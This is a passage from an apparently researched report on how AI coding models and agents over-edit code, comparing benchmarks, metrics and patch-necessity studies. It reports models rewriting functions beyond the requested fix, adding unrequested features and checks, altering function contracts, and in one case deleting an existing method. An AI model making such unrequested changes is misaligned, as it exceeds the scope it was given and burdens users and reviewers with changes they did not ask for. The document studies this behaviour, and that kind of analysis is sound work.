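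Giving stronger models more time to reason made little difference. GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort, and o3 scored 97% at every effort level. These scores leave little room for improvement, so they are weak evidence of how extra reasoning affects answers to harder problems.

Cutting off the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Limiting Phi-4-reasoning to 1,024 tokens reduced its accuracy from 72% to 53%, probably in part because it often reached the limit before giving an answer. A model would instead need to match the amount of reasoning to each problem. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which tests for both too much and too little reasoning, found that none of 33 models achieved the best balance between them.

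### Money and energy

Long reasoning can cost much more than surplus text in the visible answer. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 arithmetic answers would cost about $4 with Phi-4 and $61 with Phi-4-reasoning. Surplus visible text from the most expensive model on YapBench cost only $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. A company may therefore save more by reducing reasoning on easy questions than by asking for shorter replies.

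Energy use also rises with length, because a model needs additional computation for each token it generates. But token counts alone aren't enough to compare energy use across models, since a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model. A short answer can also use more energy overall if it leaves out something the user needs and the model has to answer a follow-up question.

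## How is over-editing measured when the smallest fix is known?

Length alone doesn't reveal over-editing, because a model can rewrite a function without making it longer. One way to measure over-editing is to plant a small bug in working code, ask a model to fix it, and compare the model's edit with the edit that restores the original code.

Zhu and colleagues, whose benchmark works this way, describe an extreme case. A Python function had an off-by-one error in one line, and correcting that line was enough to pass all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to check the inputs, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests, none of which required these additions.

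They then gave the broken function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed the tests every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so some models could evidently fix the bug without rewriting the rest of the function.

### How the benchmark works

Zhu and colleagues took 400 functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. A program inserted bugs into each function using fixed rules, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, swapping plus and minus, or shifting a list index by one. It made one such change in 232 functions and two in the other 168. They kept only the altered functions that failed their tests.

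The functions average about 10 lines of code, and the longest has 34. Half of the reference repairs change a single token, and none affects more than two lines. A token here is a unit of Python code, such as a name, number, operator or bracket, not the kind that AI companies charge for.

The model receives a description of what the function should do, the damaged code and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The word "complete" could suggest that the function is unfinished, so some of the measured over-editing may be a response to the prompt.

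### Excess edit distance

The main measure is based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Zhu and colleagues count these edits in tokens and divide by the length of the longer version:

```
d(X, Y) = token edits between X and Y / tokens in the longer version
E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

C is the corrupted function, G is the reference repair and M is the model's repair. E is the excess edit distance.

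Suppose a buggy function has 40 tokens and the reference repair changes one of them. The distance d(G, C) is 1/40, or 0.025. A model corrects the same token and inserts 60 more, so its version has 100 tokens and is 61 edits from the buggy one. Its distance is 61/100, or 0.61, and the excess is 0.61 − 0.025 = 0.585.

An excess of 0 means the model's edit is as large as the reference repair, relative to the length of the code. The value can be slightly negative if the model finds a smaller fix.

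The distance is relative, so it is a poor guide to the absolute amount of new code. If the model in the example had inserted 160 tokens instead of 60, the excess would have risen only from 0.585 to 0.78. Adding the same 60 tokens to a 400-token function would give an excess of just 0.13. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its own measure, the share of lines changed. Changing 1 line out of 3 gives the same score as changing 10 out of 30, although the larger change is probably more work for maintainers.

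Zhu and colleagues also calculate added cognitive complexity, the complexity of the model's repair minus that of the reference repair. An unnecessary `if` inside a loop, for example, adds 2. Renaming every variable would add none but could produce a large excess edit distance, so each measure detects changes that the other can miss.

### Do the measures match reviewers' judgement?

Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same function and passed its tests. The developers chose which one was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code, without knowing which models had written them.

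| Measure | Agreement on which is easier to review | Agreement on which is more faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Excess edit distance | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Added cognitive complexity | 72.7% | 69.2% |

The repair that most of the developers preferred almost always had the lower excess edit distance. This result leaves out pairs without a clear majority, and the developers were acquaintances of the researchers, though from outside their group. The test is good evidence that the measure can rank two repairs of the same function, but it doesn't show how large an excess has to be before it bothers a reviewer.

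A bug may have more than one reasonable fix, so a large excess doesn't always mean the model did unnecessary work. One person examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Unnecessary edits therefore appeared in 82.3% of the 96 clear cases, though with a sample this size the true share could plausibly be between 74% and 89%.

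The choice of unit also affects the result. CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity between programs, gives higher scores for long stretches of matching text. In two examples, o4-mini fixed the bug and renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. GPT-4.1's rewrite was larger, but it counted as the smaller edit under CodeBLEU because o4-mini's renamed variables interrupted more stretches of matching text. When measured by token edits, o4-mini's change was smaller.

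### Results by model

The table shows some of the results, with reasoning off except in the last column. GPT-5's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so its first figures are for minimal reasoning.

| Model | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity | Excess edit distance with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.079 | 0.31 | 0.060 |
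| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% | 0.101 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.115 | 0.11 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 | 0.145 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 0.36 | 0.149 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 0.397 | 2.88 | 0.438 |

In a 100-token function that stays the same length, an excess of 0.07 means seven more edits than necessary, and 0.30 means 30 more. So the difference between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is large enough for a reviewer to notice.

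Zhu and colleagues emphasise that a model can have a high Pass@1 and still make large edits. Their clearest example is GPT-5.5, which repairs about four in five functions but has more than four times the excess edit distance of Opus 4.7. Across all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, however, models that repair more functions tend to rewrite less, with a correlation of about −0.87 between Pass@1 and excess edit distance. Better models may find the bug more reliably and so rewrite less, or large rewrites may introduce mistakes that make the tests fail. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

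Newer models don't always over-edit less. The excess fell from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6, but rose from 0.201 for DeepSeek V3 to 0.275 for DeepSeek V3.2. The study doesn't include later models such as Opus 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Opus 4.6 has the lowest excess in the study, at 0.060 with reasoning on, yet Anthropic describes this model as prone to overengineering. Both can be true because fixing a one-token bug gives a model few opportunities to add files or abstractions. A model that keeps its edits small in this test can still build too much when a user asks for a new feature.

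Reasoning has little consistent effect. Zhu and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, using only the functions that each model repaired correctly both times. Reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models, but not for Opus 4.7, and it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. A model can evidently use the extra reasoning either to find the exact error or to think of more cases to handle.

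Larger models don't reliably make smaller edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest models are hard to compare with the others because they repaired so few functions.

### Which bugs lead to rewrites?

Models rewrote the most when the bug involved selecting part of a list. The table lists the six kinds of bug that Zhu and colleagues found to be most associated with over-editing.

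| Kind of bug | Example of the code affected | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong start or end of a slice | `x[a:b]` | 87.4% | 0.353 | 1.25 |
| Wrong list index | `list[i]` | 78.0% | 0.244 | 1.14 |
| Reversed sort order | `reverse=True` | 70.9% | 0.239 | 0.80 |
| Wrong comparison | `x < y` | 79.9% | 0.210 | 0.78 |
| Inverted condition | `if cond:` | 77.8% | 0.207 | 1.46 |
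| Wrong check for a special case | `if not list:` | 79.1% | 0.205 | 0.94 |

Of the six bug types, models repaired slice bugs most often but also made the largest edits to them, so difficulty doesn't explain this pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the cause is ambiguity. A wrong index might be a simple slip, or it might be a sign that the function doesn't handle short lists. A model that treats it as the second problem may add checks as well as correct the index.

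The slice result is less certain than the others. Only 3 of the 400 functions in the main benchmark contain a slice bug. The analysis of bug types used 2,000 damaged functions, but these came from the same 400 originals, so a few unusual functions could have affected the average.

### What do models add or change?

GPT-5.5 labelled 8,195 passing repairs by five models to describe the excess, and could give one repair several labels. About 32% of the repairs had no excess, while 6% (530) had an excess of at least 0.5. The last column of the table is an estimate that combines the shares for repairs with different amounts of excess.

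| Type | Example | Share of the 530 largest rewrites | Share of all passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | Accepting strings, lists and JSON data when only one check was wrong | 64.2% | about 25% |
| Data-flow rewrite | Replacing a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops | 63.2% | about 14% |
| Contract drift | Saving results in a different file format | 34.7% | about 19% |
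| Feature accretion | Adding curves, labels and a grid to a plot | 23.6% | about 12% |
| Dependency fallback | Adding a built-in word list in case a library's list is missing | 3.2% | less than 1% |

Defensive generalisation means adding broad checks or fallbacks, and a data-flow rewrite means solving the task again in a different way. Both mainly create work for the reviewer. Contract drift is more serious because it changes what the function returns or does to other data. In one case, the original function wrote one record per line to a file, but GPT-5.5's repair wrote a single JSON list. The repair passed the tests, but it could have broken any other program that read the file line by line.

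Contract drift also appears in small edits. GPT-5.5 found it in 18% of repairs with an excess edit distance above 0 but no more than 0.1, so a low distance doesn't guarantee that the rest of the function behaves as before.

These shares depend on GPT-5.5's judgement, and GPT-5.5 also wrote 213 of the 530 largest rewrites. Leaving out its own repairs lowers the share with defensive generalisation from 64% to 53%, so defensive generalisation is especially common in GPT-5.5's repairs. When five models labelled another sample, they agreed well on feature accretion (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on contract drift (0.40), so the contract drift figures are rough estimates.

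### Scoring each bug separately

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai and colleagues, 2026) plants as many as four bugs in one program and gives a model credit for each one it fixes. It uses two measures:

```
Precision = edited lines that help to fix a bug / all edited lines
Recall = bugs fixed / bugs planted
```

To check the model's edit for one bug, a program combines it with the reference fixes for all the other bugs, then runs the tests. It also looks for the smallest part of the edit that still passes. In the main benchmark, a model can get credit for up to two more lines per bug than the reference fix has, but only if its own fix needs them.

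Suppose a program has two one-line bugs. A model edits ten lines and fixes both. Of those ten lines, its first fix needs one and its second needs three, so precision is 40% (4/10) and recall is 100%. If another model fixes one bug with a single line and leaves the other, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. The program still fails its tests, so the second model scores zero on Pass@1.

The main benchmark has 5,751 programs with single-line bugs. A further 484 programs have multi-line bugs, and some are repository files of up to 1,222 lines. The table shows results for the multi-line bugs. Every model's prompt included an instruction to make minimal edits.

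| Model | Programs that pass their tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4% | 45.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |

GPT-5.5 passes the tests about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its precision is 17 points lower. Zhu and colleagues also found larger edits from GPT-5.5 than from Gemini or Opus 4.7. Because the two results agree, the difference is less likely to come from one benchmark's choice of bugs or prompt.

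Kimi K2.6 looks much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' study, where its excess was only moderate. Part of the reason may be that precision includes failed repairs. If a model edits only the faulty line but gets it wrong, its precision is 0%, although it hasn't over-edited. Kimi repaired fewer than half of these programs, so failed repairs account for part of its low precision. Excess edit distance avoids this problem by including only passing repairs, but it doesn't measure the edits in failed ones.

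Without the instruction to make minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision on a sample of single-line bugs fell by 40 points, and no model reached 60%. When models could revise their work up to three times, they fixed more bugs, but their precision stayed about the same or fell. Giving them test results and error messages didn't improve precision either. Even Claude Code's precision was only about 50%.

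Chai and colleagues also examined repairs that passed the tests and fixed every planted bug but fell short of full precision. In 67% of these, the main fault was changing code that was already correct. Another 10% had redundant checks, and 8% were complete rewrites. These figures aren't directly comparable with the shares above for defensive generalisation and data-flow rewrites, which cover only very large edits and allow several labels. About 2% of the repairs lost precision because the model fixed a real bug in the reference solution, an edit many users would welcome.

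Precision correlated fairly well (0.72) with experienced programmers' ratings of how targeted a repair was. Low precision may also be a sign of hidden errors. The researchers took 216 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests and submitted them to the programming website LeetCode, which has more extensive tests. LeetCode rejected four, which had an average precision of 25%, compared with 45% for the accepted repairs. Four rejections are too few for a firm conclusion, but a larger rewrite gives a model more chances to introduce an error that the tests miss.

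### Counting lines that the tests don't run

Researchers can also look for excess without knowing the smallest fix. In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced ExcessCode, a measure based on changed lines that the tests never run. Their CanItEdit benchmark has 105 Python tasks, each with a short and a detailed version of the instructions. The tasks include new features as well as bug fixes, so ExcessCode applies to more kinds of work than the other two measures.

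GPT-4 scored 0.15 with the detailed instructions, while most of the open models scored between 0.3 and 0.9. It is unclear what these scores mean, because Cassano and colleagues define ExcessCode as a fraction of the changed lines, which cannot exceed 1, but report one score of 2.79. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) instead describes ExcessCode as a number of lines, and reports 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.47 for the smaller phi4. The margins of error are large enough that the difference between these two models could be due to chance.

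ExcessCode has a more basic weakness, which Goel and colleagues point out for all measures of this kind: a test can run a line that the task doesn't require. Input checks at the start of a function run whenever a test calls the function, so most of the 60 lines GPT-5.4 inserted could have counted as necessary.

The invented example below compares the three measures on the 40-token function from earlier. The reference fix changes one token in one line, and ExcessCode is given in lines.

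| Model's edit | Excess edit distance | Precision | ExcessCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the reference fix | 0 | 1/1 = 100% | 0 |
| Makes the fix and adds nine lines (60 tokens) of checks, six of which the tests run | 0.585 | 1/10 = 10% | 3 |
| Uses a different fix that needs three lines and changes 8 tokens | 0.175 | 3/3 = 100% | 0 |
| Edits the right line but doesn't fix the bug | Not counted | 0/1 = 0% | Not counted |

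Excess edit distance penalises the alternative fix, even though that fix contains nothing unnecessary. Precision doesn't penalise it, but can't distinguish a failed repair from an unnecessary one. ExcessCode misses two thirds of the surplus checks.

ExcessCode can also count necessary lines as excess if the tests are incomplete. This is a small problem for CanItEdit, whose tests run nearly every line of the reference solutions. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) compared CanItEdit with EDIT-Bench, a benchmark based on real developer requests, whose tests ran an average of only 65% of the changed lines in correct solutions. ExcessCode would count the other 35% as excess, whether or not the user needed them.

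Better coverage doesn't ensure that tests detect unwanted changes. One EDIT-Bench task is to add dropout, which randomly disables parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly, change the size of other layers and still pass. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur conclude that such tests are more reliable for checking whether a model made the requested edit than whether it made only that edit.

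### How far do results from planted bugs apply?

Zhu and colleagues' functions average only 10 lines, so their results may understate over-editing. Chai and colleagues found that precision fell as programs became longer and contained more bugs. A model working on a long file also has more correct code it could change.

The lack of a bug report could make the edits larger. A developer usually says what went wrong, for example that the last item is missing from a list. Zhu and colleagues' prompt describes what the function should do but not how it fails, so the model has to look for anything that might be wrong.

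The type of planted bug matters too. Chai and colleagues had language models write the bugs because simple operator changes were too easy in a pilot, where leading models scored at least 90% on both precision and passing the tests. Zhu and colleagues used similar simple changes and still found widespread over-editing. The prompts may explain much of this difference, since only Chai and colleagues asked for minimal edits by default. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to preserve the original code, the models over-edited less.

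To test whether their bugs were realistic, Chai and colleagues asked programmers to distinguish them from bugs in another benchmark, DebugBench. The programmers were right 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. But Chai and colleagues describe DebugBench as synthetic elsewhere in the paper, so this result doesn't show that the planted bugs resemble those that developers make.

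Both benchmarks also leave out requests for new features, where over-editing can be just as harmful. In one EDIT-Bench task, the user asked for a new `save_table` method, and 5 of the 12 best models removed the existing `print_table` method. Planted bugs can't measure this, because a new feature has no earlier working version to restore. Most changes to whole repositories pose the same problem, because researchers can compare them only with a human developer's patch or check them against the project's tests.

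## Are coding agents' larger patches really bloated?

Coding agents' patches are often more than twice as long as human developers' patches. On the best-known benchmark, most of the extra length is tests and documentation, and the share of code needed to pass the project's tests is about the same for agents as for developers.

### How much longer are the patches?

Luo and colleagues took the patches of 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in November 2025. For each issue a system resolved, they divided the size of its patch by the size of the developer's, then averaged these ratios for each system. The table gives the median of the 28 averages.

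| Measure | Agents compared with developers |
|---|---|
| Lines added plus lines deleted | +121.78% |
| Lines added minus lines deleted | +80.91% |
| Files edited | +13.06% |
| Change in cyclomatic complexity | +43.99% |

Every system changed more lines than the developers did, but three had less net growth and six added less complexity.

Averaging the ratios of agent to developer patch size gives a lot of weight to small fixes. Suppose a developer changes 2 lines for one issue and 40 for another, while an agent changes 12 and 40. The ratios are 6 and 1, which average 3.5, so the agent's patches are 250% larger on average, although it changed only 24% more lines in total.

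Tests and scripts for reproducing a bug also inflate the figures. The most extreme system, Zai's agent with the model GLM 4.6, changed 15,143% more lines than developers, and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained such files. These files don't explain all of the excess, because five systems had none in their successful patches and still changed between 18% and 98% more lines than developers.

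The same model can produce patches of very different sizes in different harnesses. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 82% more lines than developers did when it ran in a harness called Lingxi, and 691% more when it ran in SWE-agent. Luo and colleagues looked for features of the systems that might explain such differences.

| Feature of the system | Average increase in changed lines |
|---|---|
| Revises its patch repeatedly | +406% |
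| Doesn't revise its patch repeatedly | +96% |
| Among the 12 that resolve the most issues | +223% |
| Among the 12 that resolve the fewest | +118% |
| Sees code organised by structure, such as whole functions | +73% |
| Selects code to read as it works | +106% |
| Has the full repository as context | +221% |
| Sees a fixed window of code | +300% |

The format in which a system writes its patch did not significantly affect the number of changed lines. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for small patches did not produce smaller ones.

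Luo and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent solve problems also enlarge its patches. This is plausible, but the systems differ in many ways, and those that revise their work may simply write more tests. The typical difference is also smaller than the gap between the averages. If you pick a successful patch at random from each group, the one from a system that revises its work is larger only about 60% of the time. A minority of huge patches must therefore account for much of the gap between 406% and 96%.

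### Undoing one block at a time

Goel and colleagues analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI (6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE) to find out whether the extra edits are needed. A program replayed each run to identify which step wrote each line, then split the final patch into blocks, which are stretches of changed lines in one file. Changes separated by only one unchanged line count as one block, as does a new file.

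The program then undid each block separately and reran the task's tests. The main result is the patch's necessity precision:

```
necessity precision = blocks whose removal makes the tests fail / all blocks
```

Goel and colleagues calculate it for code blocks only. SWE-bench Verified replaces the test files before grading, so removing an agent's tests usually can't affect the result.

In an invented example, a website's search treats "Paris" and "paris" as different words. An agent fixes this with a patch of five code blocks. The tests run searches through the website.

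| Block | What it does | Tests after undoing only this block | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores capital letters when comparing words | Fail | Needed |
| 2 | Returns an empty list if the search term is missing, instead of an error | Pass | Unneeded |
| 3 | Records every search in a log file | Pass | Unneeded |
| 4 | Adds a required `language` setting to the search function | Fail | Needed |
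| 5 | Supplies `language` where the website calls the function | Fail | Needed |

The necessity precision is 3/5, or 0.6. But two of the three blocks counted as needed belong to the `language` setting, which nobody requested. They count only because they depend on each other, like the renamed function in the photo-backup example. Undoing both together would leave a working search, so only one of the five blocks is needed.

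The method can also overcount unneeded code. If two blocks each fix the bug independently, the tests still pass when either one is removed, so the method counts both as unneeded even though one has to stay.

The size of the blocks also affects the score. All 300 lines of a new file count as needed if the tests use a single function in it. Half of the developers' patches have only one code block, and such patches always score 1 because undoing the block would restore the original code.

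The verdicts depend on the quality of the tests. OpenAI points out that tests from real pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. For example, if a test requires the exact wording of an error message, the code that produces that wording would count as needed.

### Most of the surplus is tests and documentation

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. The ratio falls to 1.09 without test files, and to 0.86 for code alone. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark keeps the developer's tests in a separate patch for grading, so the 2.33 ratio counts the model's tests but not the developer's.

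The 0.86 figure for code seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that five systems wrote no tests but still changed more lines than developers. Those systems are older, and their line counts include comments and documentation. The two studies also average differently. The 0.86 is a ratio of total line counts, which gives small fixes less weight than an average of ratios does.

Goel and colleagues count an edit as extra if it changes a test file or isn't needed to pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of extra edits were in tests, 21% in code and 13% in documentation. The remaining 5% changed only comments or formatting.

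Many reviewers would want the tests. The researchers measured how useful the tests were by planting 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had changed and running several sets of tests.

| Tests | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests that the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's tests for the task | 77.1% |

The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. But in patches that contained both test edits and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code. A reviewer who removed that code would have to remove or rewrite those tests as well.

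### Is the code as necessary as developers' code?

Agents' patches had an average necessity precision of 0.887 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.864 for developers' patches. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three left significantly more.

In the average agent patch, about 11% of code blocks were unneeded. This average includes the many patches with a single code block, which can't score below 1. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, about 26% of agents' blocks were unneeded, compared with 33% of developers'. In patches with at least two blocks, agents scored about 0.75 on average and developers 0.73. Agents do about as well as developers by each calculation, but the apparent excess varies a good deal from one calculation to another.

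Most blocks of unneeded code change how the program behaves. For each block, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote small programs that called the changed code with various inputs, and the researchers ran them with and without the block. The results differed for 89% of the blocks. For example, some blocks raised an error on an input that the original code accepted, while others hid an error. The remaining 11% were mostly redundant checks.

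Running the same programs on the developer's version helps distinguish useful additions from unrequested ones. In the search example, block 2 makes the agent's version return an empty list when the search term is missing. If the developer's version does the same, the agent has added something the developer wanted but the tests didn't cover. If the developer's version still gives an error, the agent has changed behaviour that the developer left alone.

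| Behaviour of the developer's version | Share of agents' unneeded blocks |
|---|---|
| Matches the agent's patch with the block | 35.5% |
| Matches the agent's patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Matches neither, or gives mixed results | 8.5% |
| The block had no detectable effect | 11.5% |

More than a third of the blocks that could be removed without making the tests fail had a counterpart in the developer's solution. Goel and colleagues used this comparison to build a stricter oracle that also checks behaviour the tests leave out. It counts a block as needed if removing it makes the tests fail, or if the block produces behaviour that the developer's version shares.

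The stricter oracle reverses the comparison between agents and developers.

| A block is needed if its removal... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes the tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes the tests fail or removes behaviour found in the developer's version | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes the tests fail or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The result reverses because the stricter oracle compares a developer's block with the developer's own patch, so any block that changes behaviour automatically counts as needed, whereas an agent's block has to match someone else's solution. Agents are slightly ahead again under the third standard, which treats agents and developers alike.

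The stricter oracle is therefore a poor way to decide whether agents or developers write more unnecessary code. It is more useful for estimating how much code agents add that the developer didn't, about 7.5% of the code blocks in an average patch. Some of those additions could be improvements the developer overlooked.

Two further checks support the method. When the researchers simultaneously undid all the blocks that the stricter oracle marked as unneeded, 99.8% of the patches still passed, so two blocks were rarely marked as unneeded only because each could replace the other. Of the blocks that the task's tests marked as unneeded, 43% were outside any function the developer had changed, compared with 18% of all the agents' code blocks. However, no human reviewers have yet judged whether the flagged code should be removed.

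### Larger tasks have more surplus code

Most of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, which span five programming languages, require new features. Agents' patches contain about 28 blocks on average, compared with 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Code makes up 58% of the extra edits and tests 26%, so the patches for these tasks aren't larger mainly because agents add tests.

Agents still do about as well as developers, with an average necessity precision of 0.797 compared with 0.785. A feature request leaves more decisions open than a bug report, and both agents and developers write code that the tests don't require. For example, a new export function might need a sensible file name even if no test checks it.

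The lower scores on DeepSWE don't prove that agents pad their code more on large tasks. Single-block patches raise the average on SWE-bench Verified, and they are probably rare on DeepSWE. Among SWE-bench Verified patches with several code blocks, agents scored about 0.75, below their DeepSWE average.

Weak tests can make the measure almost useless for detecting excess code. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of larger tasks, only about half of the developers' own code was needed to pass the tests (scores of 0.48 to 0.50), and the other half is unlikely to have been padding. The two models tested on it scored higher than the developers, at about 0.60.

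### When do agents write the unneeded code?

Goel and colleagues found that little of the surplus code was left over from debugging, such as print statements an agent added while looking for a bug and never removed. On SWE-bench Verified, only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or testing an idea. This contradicts the prediction they recorded before the main experiment, that much of the surplus would come from debugging.

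Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code blocks while making what they presented as the fix, and another 11% while revising it. GPT-6.1 Sol labeled most of the steps behind these figures. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with it on whether a step was debugging in 89% of cases.

Code written during revision seems only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code in the first fix (about 29% of blocks, compared with 25%). This makes it less likely that the larger patches from systems that revise their work are mostly unneeded code, though Luo and colleagues studied older systems.

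If agents usually regard the surplus code as part of the solution, tidying up after debugging won't remove much of it. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend pruning patches after the agent finishes and changing how developers train the models.

### Differences between models

The table gives results for ten of the 18 models. The second column compares total lines of code with the developers' total for the same tasks.

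| Author of the patch | Code lines relative to developers | Resolve rate, SWE-bench Verified | Necessity precision, SWE-bench Verified | Necessity precision, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.74 | 76.0% | 0.946 | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 76.4% | 0.929 | 0.821 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.86 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 0.814 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.91 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 0.790 |
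| Kimi K3 | 0.86 | 88.4% | 0.897 | 0.822 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.85 | 84.4% | 0.889 | 0.749 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.84 | 79.4% | 0.887 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.36 | 81.4% | 0.789 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.32 | 82.4% | 0.765 | 0.748 |
| Developers | 1.00 | – | 0.864 | 0.785 |

The clearest difference in unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified is between the Gemini Flash models and the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolve almost the same share of issues, but Gemini leaves 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet.

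A patch's size doesn't always show how much of its code is necessary. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol write almost the same amount of code relative to developers, but more of Sonnet 5's code is necessary.

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's resolve rate is almost uncorrelated with how necessary its code is (−0.10). On DeepSWE, the correlation is −0.59, so models that solve more tasks tend to leave more unneeded code. Little of this pattern comes from stronger models solving harder tasks, since the correlation was still −0.52 after the researchers adjusted for which tasks each model had solved. Stronger models may leave more unneeded code because they write code to handle more cases, but nobody has tested this.

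Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest necessity precision on DeepSWE, which fits Anthropic's description of it as a literal model. But it resolves about half of the tasks, compared with two thirds for Opus 5.5, so a developer might reasonably accept some surplus code from Opus 5.5 to get more working features.

These rankings differ from those on planted bugs, where GPT-5.5 made much larger edits than Claude Opus 4.7. On SWE-bench Verified, the GPT and Claude models overlap. The newer models or the different tasks could explain the change.

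The harness made little difference to necessity. Three models averaged 0.926 in Claude Code and 0.923 in Copilot CLI on the same tasks. Harnesses may affect how many tests and scripts an agent leaves in its patch more than how much of its code is needed.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Tests can show that a block of code is unneeded, but not whether a project's maintainers would mind it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI.

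The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so 100% would be an unrealistic standard. METR divided each model's score by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of the issues would have an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

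This is sometimes cited as evidence of bloat, but the study can't show how often excess was the reason. Maintainers chose between three main reasons for a rejection:

- The patch didn't properly fix the issue.
- It broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality.

The third group includes verbosity, poor style and breaches of the project's conventions, so a concise patch with badly named variables and a correct patch with 50 unnecessary lines would both fall into it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style.

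GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than the Claude models' patches, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. All five models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not apply to current models.

METR made the review more lenient by removing leftover debugging files beforehand and telling maintainers to ignore missing or inadequate tests. But the review was also harsh because the agents, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. A maintainer who would normally ask for an extra check to be removed and then accept the next version had to record a rejection.

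### What large patches cost reviewers

Larger agent patches attract more discussion. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by agents and found a correlation of about 0.6 between the size of the change and review effort, measured by counting reviews and comments.

Size alone was a good predictor of which later pull requests would be among the most demanding fifth, ranking a demanding pull request above an ordinary one 93% of the time. On repositories that the prediction method hadn't seen, the figure fell to 65%, compared with 50% for chance, so what counts as a demanding patch evidently depends on the project. Counting comments also misses the time a reviewer spends reading without writing anything.

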